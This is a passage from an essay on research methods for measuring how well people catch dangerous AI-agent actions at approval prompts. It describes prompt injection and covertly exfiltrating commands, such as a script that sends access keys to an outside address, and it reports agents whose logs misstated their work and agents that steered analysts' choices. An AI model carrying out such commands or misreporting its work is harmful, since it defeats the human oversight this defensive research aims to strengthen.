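A planted approval prompt determines when participants check the agent and most of what they see, which is a command. In a supervised session, participants choose when to look and what to look at, and they can use the rest of the job as context. That is closer to how people review long stretches of agent work, since few people will watch 45 minutes of it step by step. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops, but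 the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

### Feeling in control, checking, and checking the right thing

The most detailed study of this kind is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote a function, which the participant could read, edit, run with their own inputs or ask the agent about. The function had to pass automated checks before it could be submitted. The researchers told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

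The agent's work was correct in two of each person's six tasks. Two others had a visible failure, where the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. The last two had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the checks. For example, one task was to add up a member's charges, and the defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

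Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people often conflate. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully participants think they checked. Behavioural oversight is the checking that an observer can see, such as rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether the participant found and fixed the defect. In this study, results for the same participants differed widely across the three measures.

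Participants did more than the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result (92%), but fixed the defect in only 28 (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect got through, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, average confidence was barely higher when participants caught the defect (4.30) than when they missed it (4.12).

The researchers also traced how far each person got, which shows where the 43 misses came from:

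| How far the participant got | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Added a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| **Total** | **43** |

In the 34 misses in the first three rows, the participant never produced any evidence of the defect. Telling these people to pay closer attention to the screen would have done little good; they needed a reason to try a refund. The five who misread revealing output are more like someone who approves a plainly dangerous command.

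The last row matters for anyone adapting this design to approvals, because a person who recognises a dangerous action can deny it without knowing how to repair anything. Counting everyone who recognised the defect, including those who couldn't fix it, raises the figure from 28 of 71 to 32 of 71, or 45%. Researchers should decide beforehand whether to measure how many people notice the defect or how many fix it.

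Researchers also need to decide beforehand which checks would reveal each fault. For the prompt `python3 setup.py`, that means opening the script. Scrolling up through the agent's log might look just as diligent on a recording, but it wouldn't reveal a danger inside the file. Sorting checks this way takes judgment. When Dissanayake and colleagues coded people's messages and test code by hand, a second coder who independently coded about a quarter of the material agreed with the first 75% of the time.

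### Which measurements were worth collecting

Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. None of the watch's measures differed reliably between caught and missed defects. The glasses also recorded pulse, but the signal was too noisy to use. Overall, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute in tasks where they caught the defect, but the pattern reversed among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other.

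Simpler records, such as time on task, did better. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), which fits with stopping to read and think. But the difference in total time is partly a result of success, because someone who finds a defect then has to repair it and test the repair. Time until the first revealing check would be a better measure.

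Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was also more useful than asking how confident they were. The same 16 people rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the defect they caught. The ratings were useful only for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because people who generally rated themselves highly didn't check more than people who rated themselves low.

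Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success varied more by defect than by skill or experience, from 8% on one task to 75% on the refund task, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which six defects the researchers wrote.

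### What makes people look more closely

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better, but they didn't check more often, since about nine in ten had already been doing some extra checking. One participant said the feedback suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also have contributed. The results from the first three tasks are the better guide to how people perform when they have no particular reason to be suspicious.

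A visible failure may have a similar effect that quickly wears off. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. This would be important if it held up, because agents usually do many things correctly between mistakes. But the second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Their totals also don't quite match. The two groups add up to 13 fixes out of 35, but elsewhere they report 40%, which is 14. If the extra fix belongs in the smaller group, that group's rate would double.

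Laboratory studies also remove one of the most common reasons people fail to supervise an agent, which is that they are doing something else. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one of 12 regular AI users described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Participants wearing smart glasses in a research session are unlikely to do that. To address this, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had each person in their first study run three tasks at once with Magentic-UI, an experimental interface for agents that use a web browser.

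Those sessions were realistic but hard to score. The people and the agent together got the aquarium task wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts, a recipe search wrong in 5 of 10, and a pizza order wrong in 1 of 9. In the pizza case, the agent's log listed three items as added to the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. People also changed their goals partway through, so the researchers had to change the criteria for success to match. One participant noticed that the agent had found five of six recipes and decided that was good enough. A simple comparison with the expected answer would wrongly count that as a missed error.

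### Replaying finished runs

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by recording one agent run and showing it to every participant. Everyone then faces the same fault, nobody has to wait for a slow agent, and nobody gets an unusually good run by luck.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used finished runs in their next two studies, each with 12 people. Participants imagined returning to a task they had given the agent, then judged whether its answer was correct. The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with a different set of tasks, so some of the difference may come from errors that were easier to spot. People's explanations are more informative than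 these percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable.

The third study compared the ordinary log with a new interface that linked a checklist to the relevant steps. Each person judged eight runs, four with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which is a difference of two judgments out of 48. The average confidence scores in the paper are precise enough to work out the counts behind those percentages:

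| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers identified | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People missed 11 errors with each interface, so the whole gain in accuracy with the new one came from two fewer false alarms. They also identified errors faster with it, taking an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. With the ordinary log, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. With the new interface they were about equally sure of both, so their confidence was no longer a useful warning. The size of this change is uncertain because it is based on so few missed errors.

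One likely cause is the checklist's green ticks. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so the interface showed a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. A participant could easily mistake that tick for independent confirmation. An approval prompt has the same weakness when the agent writes the description above its command.

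### Supervising a recording of live actions

A replay can also show the agent at work instead of its finished answer. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 imitation websites, each containing one dark pattern. A dark pattern is a design trick that steers people into something they may not want, such as sharing data through a pre-ticked box. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing the other eight. They could pause the recording, let it play to approve the agent's actions, or skip it to reject them. The researchers didn't tell them the study was about dark patterns.

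Tang and colleagues write that oversight reduced the number of people who fell for the trick in 14 of the 16 tasks. But their table shows that fewer people fell for it in ten tasks and more did in two, while the other four showed no change because everyone already avoided the trick. About 11 people faced each trick in each condition, and one of the two increases is a difference of one person.

The larger difficulty is working out how much of the improvement came from the people. Tang and colleagues had first tested Operator by itself, and it avoided 11 of the 16 tricks without help. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, a participant who simply let them play would have avoided those tricks too. Average avoidance in those 11 tasks was 98%. In the other five, Operator had stopped to ask the user what to do, and these tell us more about supervision:

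| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |

The average for these five rose from 33% to 54%. Even 54% may overstate how well the supervisors did, because skipping a recording counted as avoiding the trick. Many participants stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. That was often sensible, but every website contained a trick, so the study couldn't measure how often they would have stopped a harmless run. Anthropic also reported no false block rate for its planted-request test.

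Participants also noticed less while supervising. They reported seeing no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Some of this narrowed attention probably comes from the recording itself, because viewers can't scroll down the page or open another tab.

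Researchers who use playback can reduce these problems by letting participants open the websites or files that the agent used and by mixing in clean runs. They should also record when someone stops the agent and ask why, because a person who stops a run before the fault appears hasn't caught it, and someone who stops at the right moment may have objected to something else. If the participant lets the fault pass, the recording can keep playing, since no real account or file is at risk.

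However, a recorded session can't change in response to a correction. In everyday use, people often tell an agent to try another way and then see what it does. Studying that behaviour requires a live agent, or recorded continuations for the responses people are most likely to give.

### When the agent has a preference

Supervisors can also lose their independence when the agent has done nothing wrong. In October 2026 Anthropic published an experiment by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, which the Romanian news agency Mediafax describes in detail. Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what) used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms and recommend whether to expand it.

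Along the way they made four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. The researchers secretly assigned each agent one of the two at random and told it to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language report on the experiment, gives rates of 81% to 92% across the four decisions. Without the agent's influence, the analysts would have chosen that option about 50% of the time, so 86% overstates how often the agent determined their choice. If they had followed the agent in some decisions and split evenly in the rest, the agent would have determined about 72% of the decisions.

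A clearer sign of influence is that analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's case switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed.

Here, too, people's sense of control was a poor guide to how much the agent had influenced them. Afterwards, 52% said the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. Yet according to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced them about as much as it influenced those who gave it the leading role. 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one explanation of their choices, but only 15% said where the arguments came from.

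None of this shows that the analysts missed a danger, since both options were reasonable and a good argument is a good reason to change one's mind. The researchers had also deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary use. The agents' influence on the final recommendation was less clear. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all the farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured a different approach. With only 50 people, that difference could be due to chance.

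The method is still useful for studying approvals. Researchers could show everyone the same dangerous command and randomize whether the agent gives a persuasive reason for it. The difference in catch rates would show how much the explanation sways people. This matters in practice because Anthropic removes the agent's commentary from what auto mode's reviewer sees, while a person at the keyboard can read all of it. Researchers could also ask participants for a decision before the explanation appears and again afterwards, though writing down a first answer may make people more careful.

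### Few faults and few people

Whole sessions produce far less data per participant than a game does:

| Study | People | Faulty runs per person | Judgments of faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues (silent defects) | 36 | 2 | 71 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (third study) | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| Tang and colleagues (overseeing the agent) | 22 | 8 | 176 |

Anthropic's planted-request test had 1,053 such judgments, and "Continue? Y/N" had about 139,000. With 71 judgments, an observed rate of 39% is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 50%. Even that range is calculated as if the judgments were independent, although most come in pairs from the same person.

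Adding more faults per person is the obvious remedy, but it also changes how participants behave. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues became much better at finding silent defects after one round of feedback. In the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, half the answers were wrong and participants' only job was to judge them, so they had far more reason to look for errors than someone using an agent at work. Many redid the task themselves in the browser, which several said they wouldn't do in everyday life.

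A sensible compromise is to give each person one silent fault early in a session of mostly clean work, without feedback, and to treat their response to it as the main result. Researchers can then use later faults to study how people respond to warnings or a different interface. Using perhaps a dozen different faults across participants would keep one unusually easy or difficult fault from deciding the outcome. Researchers can hand-code only a random sample of sessions, plus every session in which someone let the fault through despite having evidence of it on the screen.

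## Writing the requests and deciding which are dangerous

A study's catch rate depends heavily on which dangerous requests its designers write. In "Continue? Y/N", players approved the most commonly missed dangerous command 64.7% of the time but seldom approved obviously destructive ones. A designer could therefore make the same people look careful or careless by choosing commands that are easy or hard to recognize as dangerous.

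Designers can limit this problem by listing the kinds of harm they want to cover and writing several requests for each. Scale X warns players about botched deletions, stolen passwords, access to files outside the project, and prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in something like a web page or an email. But prompt injection is a cause of harmful requests, not a kind of harm. An approval prompt can look the same whether the agent misunderstood its user or obeyed a stranger. In his results on scalex.dev, Alex Wauters grouped the game's commands by what they do:

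| Kind of danger | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting the whole disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the machine | Adding a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Data theft or running outside code | Installing a package with a deceptively familiar name | 33.4% |
| Reaching outside the project | Reading stored cloud passwords | 35.0% |

These averages combine commands with very different miss rates. Three of the data-theft commands ran scripts with familiar names, such as `npm run analyze`, that did more than their names suggested. Players missed these 52.5% of the time, even though the scripts' contents were on the screen, compared with 28.4% for the other data-theft commands. If both figures describe the group in the table, the three scripts account for about a fifth of its decisions and raise its miss rate by five points.

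Wauters concludes that a familiar script name roughly doubles an attack's chance of success, but the comparison can't establish this because the scripts differed from the other commands in more than their names. A proper test would show players the same script contents under a familiar name and an unfamiliar one. Some players may also have read `npm run analyze` correctly and thought it harmless, because it sent out the results of a file-size check, not passwords, and the address could have belonged to an ordinary usage-tracking service.

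The miss rate for reaching outside the project may also be high because people mainly check whether a command changes anything. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of practitioners said they were more likely to approve read-only access than other requests. But reading stored passwords is harmful even though it changes nothing, so someone relying on this check will approve it. A good set of requests includes dangerous commands that change nothing and safe commands that change something, so that people can't score well with this check alone.

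### Deciding what counts as dangerous

The most divisive command in the game displayed the user's shell profile, a settings file that the command line loads when it starts. The game treated this as dangerous because many developers keep access keys there, but 45.9% of players approved it. Some objected that the file is harmless for people who keep no secrets in it. Wauters calls the objection fair but still thinks agents shouldn't read the file directly.

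If half the players keep keys in their profile and everyone answers correctly for their own computer, the half without keys will approve the command. The game will then record a 50% miss rate, even though nobody made a mistake. Wauters reports no data on what players kept in the file, so the measured miss rate of 45.9% could reflect carelessness, good judgment or a mixture.

Missing context can also turn a sensible denial into an error. Players often blocked these three commands, all of which the game counted as safe:

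| Safe command | Blocked | What the player needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch packages from an internal address | 59% | Whether the company runs that address |
| Delete a build folder | 45% | Whether the project can recreate it |
| Stop the program using a network port | 43% | Which program that is |

A developer who doesn't know the answer has good reason to say no.

Designers also need a clear standard for what people should deny. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. Of the 34 people who had to approve or deny every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although the task didn't require a call. At most 12 approved each of the other six, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge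 pass. Together, the 34 people blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions, or 68% excluding the call. The study correctly labeled the call as overreach by its own standard, which was whether the task required the action, but few people would consider the call dangerous.

That study kept task requirements separate from personal preferences. Someone who has asked for a ride to the airport may still want the assistant to check before paying for it. People's preferences vary too much to give a single right answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 200 people what they would let a future assistant share while doing various jobs. *PrivacySIM* (2026) examines the same data and notes that few requests got the same answer from everyone.

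Wu, Yang and colleagues counted a refusal as an error if the assistant's tools needed the data. Participants refused to share a child's name 65.1% of the time, but the researchers acknowledge that a made-up name would work in some situations. A parent who refused might therefore have been marked wrong for a sensible way of protecting the child.

In a study of dangerous requests, it is safest to count a request as dangerous only if it goes beyond the task and could cause harm that almost any user would object to. Researchers can also study requests that people merely prefer to decide for themselves, but they should leave those out of the catch rate.

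### Writing pairs and fixing the context

Harmless twins are as useful in other formats as in a planted-request study, and the game had a rough equivalent. Players denied obviously destructive commands, such as deleting the whole disk, 88% of the time, and the harmless deletion of a build folder 45% of the time. They could distinguish between them, but many seem to have been reacting to deletion in general. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 23.4% of practitioners said they would never let an agent delete files. Someone with that rule denies every dangerous deletion without examining the request, so a study can detect the rule only by including safe deletions.

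The wording also shouldn't reveal which requests are dangerous. The fake workplace emails in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) contain few obvious writing errors, because such errors can make phishing easier to detect. In an approval study, participants might learn to recognize dangerous commands because they are always longer or because the agent describes them more vaguely.

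Designers then need to keep everything else the participant sees the same: the job the user gave the agent, the current folder, the earlier lines of the log, the agent's description, and any files the participant can open. Changing the job alone can reverse a decision. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how four AI models operating a phone answered permission pop-ups. In one pop-up, a calendar app asked for the user's contacts to share playlists, which makes little sense for a calendar. The models allowed it in 6 of 41 trials when their job involved a music app and in 43 of 56 when it involved the calendar. People may react less strongly, but if researchers show the safe request during one job and the dangerous request during another, they can't tell whether the request or the job affected the answers.

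Specifying the context also makes an ambiguous request usable. In the shell profile example, the log in the dangerous version could show earlier in the session that the file holds a cloud access key, while the log in the safe version could show that it holds only keyboard shortcuts. The command would be the same in both versions, but each would have a clear right answer that didn't depend on the participant's own computer.

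### Three reasons for missing a danger

A person may approve a dangerous request because they didn't read the information, didn't understand it, or weren't shown enough to recognise the danger. These causes need different remedies, but a miss rate combines them. Wauters suspects that players who approved `npm run analyze` didn't read the log closely. But they may have read it and not recognised the part that sent data over the internet.

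Wu, Yang and colleagues found some evidence that understanding matters. Their participants first chose which data the assistant needed for a job, then decided what it could share. They let it share unnecessary data 78% of the time when they had wrongly judged the data necessary, and 38% of the time when they had recognised it as unnecessary. Misunderstanding may explain much of the gap, although the people who misjudged the data may also have been more willing to share in general. The 38% figure suggests that some people understand a request and don't mind granting it.

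A matched set of requests can separate the three reasons. Suppose a developer asks the agent to make a slow website smaller, and the agent proposes running a script called `report`. In the safe version, the script saves a list of file sizes in the project folder. In the dangerous version, it also sends the project's access keys to an unknown outside address. The command and the agent's description are identical, and the participant can't open any files. Researchers randomly assign each person one version of the script and one of three displays. The results below are invented:

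| What the participant sees | Deny the dangerous script | Deny the safe script |
|---|---|---|
| Script name only | 12% | 12% |
| Script name, with the code in the log above | 35% | 13% |
| Script name, with an accurate plain-English sentence in the prompt | 85% | 13% |

When the screen shows only the script's name, the safe and dangerous versions look identical, so their denial rates can differ only by chance. The 88% who approve the dangerous script weren't shown enough to tell that it was dangerous. Telling them to be more careful would only make them deny both scripts more often.

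When the code is in the log, 65% of people still miss the danger, either because they didn't read the code or because they didn't understand it. Showing them the code again after the session, as in a planted-request study, and asking what it does helps separate the two causes. If 40 of every 65 can then describe the leak, those 40 probably missed it because they weren't paying attention, and the other 25 because they lacked the knowledge. But asking the question gives them a hint, so some of the 40 might not have understood the code without it.

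The plain-English sentence tells participants that the script will send their access keys to an outside address or, in the safe version, only save a list of file sizes. It makes the danger easier both to notice and to understand, so either or both effects could explain the rise in denials from 35% to 85%. The rise still shows that most people will deny the request once the prompt says what the script does. The researchers should write the sentence themselves rather than leave it to the agent. They should also ask the remaining 15% why they approved, since some will have overlooked the sentence and others may have thought the risk acceptable.

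### Asking experts to label the requests

At least three experts who didn't write the requests should label them, without seeing the designers' labels or anyone's answers. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* used this approach for its 24 permission requests. Pairs of experts agreed 95.8% of the time on whether to allow a request.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If two experts each reject 80% of requests at random, they will both reject 64% and both allow 4%, so they will agree 68% of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

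kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The experts agreed on 95.8% of decisions, compared with 68% expected by chance. This gives the study's reported kappa of 0.869, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When the same experts used finer categories for how necessary each permission was, kappa fell to 0.574. This suggests that researchers should score people on whether they allow or deny a request, and treat ratings of severity or necessity as rough descriptions.

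High agreement doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct. For another part of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, three people classified 120 software tools by what they do and what data they handle. They agreed closely (kappa was 0.88, and a similar statistic was 0.89). But they worked only from each tool's name, description and list of inputs, so all three could have made the same mistake if a description had concealed something.

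Experts should therefore judge each request twice, first from the screen the participant will see and then with every relevant file open. They should have a "can't tell" option both times. If they would allow a request from the screen but deny it after opening the files, a participant's approval reflects the prompt more than the participant's judgment. If they still can't tell with the files open, the scenario probably lacks a fact that the designers need to add.

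### Rating how hard a request is to catch

Researchers who send people fake scam emails to study phishing have long had to deal with some emails being harder to recognize than others. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) cites an experiment on 7,225 undergraduates in which an email about a threat to their course registration got a 37.3% click rate, compared with an average of 13.3% across all eight versions of the test. If the researchers had sent only that email, they would have measured a click rate almost three times as high.

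The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a method for rating how hard phishing emails are to spot. The rater counts the visible signs of phishing in an email, looking for 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, misleading links and threats. Up to 8 signs counts as few, 9 to 14 as some, and 15 or more as many.

The rater then scores how well the email fits its audience, giving 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points to each of four features: how closely it imitates a workplace process, how relevant it is to the recipient's work, how well it matches current events, and how much people would worry about the consequences of not clicking. The rater adds these and subtracts up to 8 points for relevant training or warnings. A total of 10 or below is a weak fit, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong. An email with few signs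 and a strong fit is very difficult to detect, while one with many signs and a weak fit is among the easiest to detect.

The score for fit can be adapted to approval prompts. In a job about making a website smaller, `npm run analyze` might get 8 points for imitating a normal process, 8 for relevance and 4 for timing, for a total of 20, which is a strong fit. With few visible signs as well, the request would rate as very difficult on the scale, and players did miss it more than any other.

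Counting warning signs works less well for commands. A command to delete the whole disk contains only one or two, so the scale would rate it as moderately difficult even with the weakest possible fit. Yet players caught 88% of obviously destructive commands. A one-line command rarely has room for nine warning signs, and a single blatant one may be enough for players to recognise the danger. Researchers could instead rate how obvious the clearest sign is and how much technical knowledge it takes to recognise.

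Difficulty ratings help researchers choose a mix of easy and hard requests and compare studies that used different ones. Researchers should rate requests before collecting data, since otherwise they could label a request difficult just because people missed it. Dawkins and Jacobs suggest that a high click rate on an easy-to-spot phishing email may mean people need better training. If many people misjudge an easy request in an approval study, researchers should first check whether the request is mislabeled or displayed confusingly.

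### Piloting and handling disputed requests

The human trial of the NEST-Phish emails had 30 paid participants. A pilot of that size can reveal badly written approval requests, but it can't measure miss rates precisely. If 15 of 30 people miss a request, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

In a pilot, researchers should ask people to briefly explain each answer, because their reasons matter more than how often they approve or deny a request. If many people deny a safe request, it may lack a fact they needed. A request labeled dangerous may be mislabeled if people give good reasons for approving it, especially if they judge the other requests well.

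Researchers should decide what to do with disputed requests before the main study. One reasonable rule is to include a request in the main results only if every expert gives it the same label with the files open. In *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently*, the experts disagreed about a contacts app that asked for phone access while the user was looking someone up. The researchers kept the request but marked it as disputed. When they excluded it and repeated their analysis of possible fixes, they reached broadly the same conclusions.

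Removing requests after seeing the results is riskier, because a researcher could raise the catch rate by dropping the ones people missed most. If researchers find a problem with a request only then, they should publish the results with and without it. Requests that experts disputed from the start can go in a separate table that shows how many participants denied each one and why, without counting approval or denial as a mistake.

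## Setting how often dangerous requests appear

After writing a set of dangerous requests, a designer has to decide how many safe ones to mix in. In real work, dangerous requests are probably rare, perhaps one in a hundred or one in a thousand. "Continue? Y/N" made about a third of its commands dangerous, which Wauters himself, writing on scalex.dev, calls a big caveat. A high base rate makes a study much cheaper to run, but it also changes how suspicious people are and how their denials should be interpreted.

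### What a denial means when danger is rare

Suppose a person catches 66.3% of dangerous requests, as the game's players did, and denies 25% of safe ones. The 25% is an assumption, because Wauters didn't publish the game's overall rate. In 1,000 prompts at a 34% base rate, this person denies about 225 dangerous requests and 165 safe ones, so 58% of their denials are right. With the same skill at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, they have about a two in three chance of catching the one dangerous request, and they deny about 250 safe ones, so only about 0.3% of their denials are right.

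| Base rate | Denials that are right | Dangerous prompts per 50-prompt session | Sessions needed for 400 dangerous prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 58% | 17 | 24 |
| 10% | 23% | 5 | 80 |
| 2% | 5% | 1 | 400 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.5 | 800 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.05 | 8,000 |

Real users of Claude Code deny only about 3% of their prompts. Cutting the false block rate from 25% to 3% would raise the bottom figure from 0.3% to about 2%, so a developer who denied a command as dangerous would still nearly always be wrong. Each wrong denial wastes her time and gives her a reason to deny less often.

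*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites earlier findings that operators who can't check whether an alarm is genuine tend to obey every alarm or ignore every alarm. Approval prompts aren't quite alarms, but they interrupt people in the same way, and they may lead to similar behavior at this base rate, where 999 of every 1,000 prompts are for harmless requests.

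The last column shows the practical difficulty of making dangerous prompts rare. Researchers can estimate a catch rate to within about five percentage points with 400 dangerous prompts. If 1 in 1,000 prompts is dangerous, reaching 400 takes 8,000 sessions and 400,000 decisions, nearly as many as the whole browser game collected, and 95% of participants would never see one.

In many experiments, people miss more targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Raising the base rate may therefore change how people behave. If it didn't, researchers could measure the catch rate and false block rate at 34%, then recalculate everything for 1 in 1,000, as in the table.

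### The low-prevalence effect

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in pictures cluttered with other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Wolfe and colleagues checked whether people in the rare condition missed more tools because they had fewer to practise on. They compared similar numbers of tools and found that people missed 41% of 40 tools that appeared 1% of the time, but 11% of 34 tools that appeared 34% of the time.

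Much of the effect comes from people needing more evidence before they report something rare, which is often sensible. Suppose that half of all dangerous commands and 5% of safe ones contact an unfamiliar web address. If 34% of all commands are dangerous, a command that contacts such an address has an 84% chance of being dangerous. If only 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance is 1%. Someone could therefore deny the command at the higher base rate and approve it at the lower one, having read it equally well both times. Whether approving it at the lower rate is wise depends on how much worse a disaster is than a needless denial.

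An experiment described in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010) raised and lowered the base rate of weapons in a smooth wave over 1,000 simulated baggage searches. People's criterion, meaning how much evidence they wanted before reporting a weapon, shifted with the base rate, but their sensitivity did not change. When weapons were rare, people also spent less time on a bag before declaring it clear.

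The pattern holds across the literature. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a base rate of 1% to 30% and one of 40% to 60%. Criterion changed by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. The change in sensitivity was 0.13, which was not clearly different from zero. The 1.8 is probably too high, because larger studies found smaller shifts, a common sign that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the eligible comparisons for lack of data.

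### Slips and wandering minds

Two other explanations matter to anyone designing an approval study, because each suggests a different remedy.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often saw the rare tool but had already pressed the key for "nothing there". They repeated the tool search with 20 young adults and let half of them press another key during the next picture to reverse their last answer. The table shows the share of tools missed.

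| Pictures containing a tool | Wolfe and colleagues | Fleck and Mitroff, answers final | Fleck and Mitroff, answers correctable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 16% | 19% | 10% |
| 1% (Wolfe) or 2% (Fleck) | 30% | 31% | 10% |

When people could correct themselves, most of the effect disappeared. Before corrections, this group had missed 27% of the rarest tools, about as many as the others. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that, if answers are correctable, researchers could safely show far more targets than people meet in real life. That would solve the problem of the 8,000 sessions, but ten people per group is weak evidence for it. Even with corrections, misses rose from 4% to 10%, and a real increase could go undetected in a group that small.

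Their participants also answered in under three seconds. Some people press yes to an approval prompt just as fast, and the command runs at once. A study can find out how many misses are slips by holding each approved command for a few seconds and letting people take the approval back. It should report the catch rate before and after these reversals.

The other explanation is boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among L shapes in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rise in misses when the T was rare.

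This complicates the criterion account because people who press "absent" out of habit while their minds are elsewhere will miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. Some lapses of attention will therefore look like a stricter criterion in the statistics. But Dewis and colleagues didn't control whose mind wandered, and some people may have reported wandering because they suspected they had just made a mistake. An approval study could ask the same question, though asking it after a quarter of the prompts would itself keep people alert.

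### Each kind of danger has its own base rate

To get enough trials with rare items, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) used data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in X-ray images of luggage, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the data covered about 200 million trials and 78 kinds of banned item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 30 kinds 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

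The relationship was roughly logarithmic, meaning each time an item became ten times rarer, players' detection rate fell by about the same number of percentage points. Frequency alone accounted for 92% of the variation between items. But the researchers were analysing an existing game and hadn't assigned the frequencies at random, so the rarest items may also have been harder to see, and some players may not have known what they looked like.

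Wolfe and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment where they did set the frequencies. They mixed several kinds of target that appeared 44%, 10% and 1% of the time, and people missed 11%, 25% and 52% respectively. People were finding a target in about half the pictures, but this didn't help them find the rare ones.

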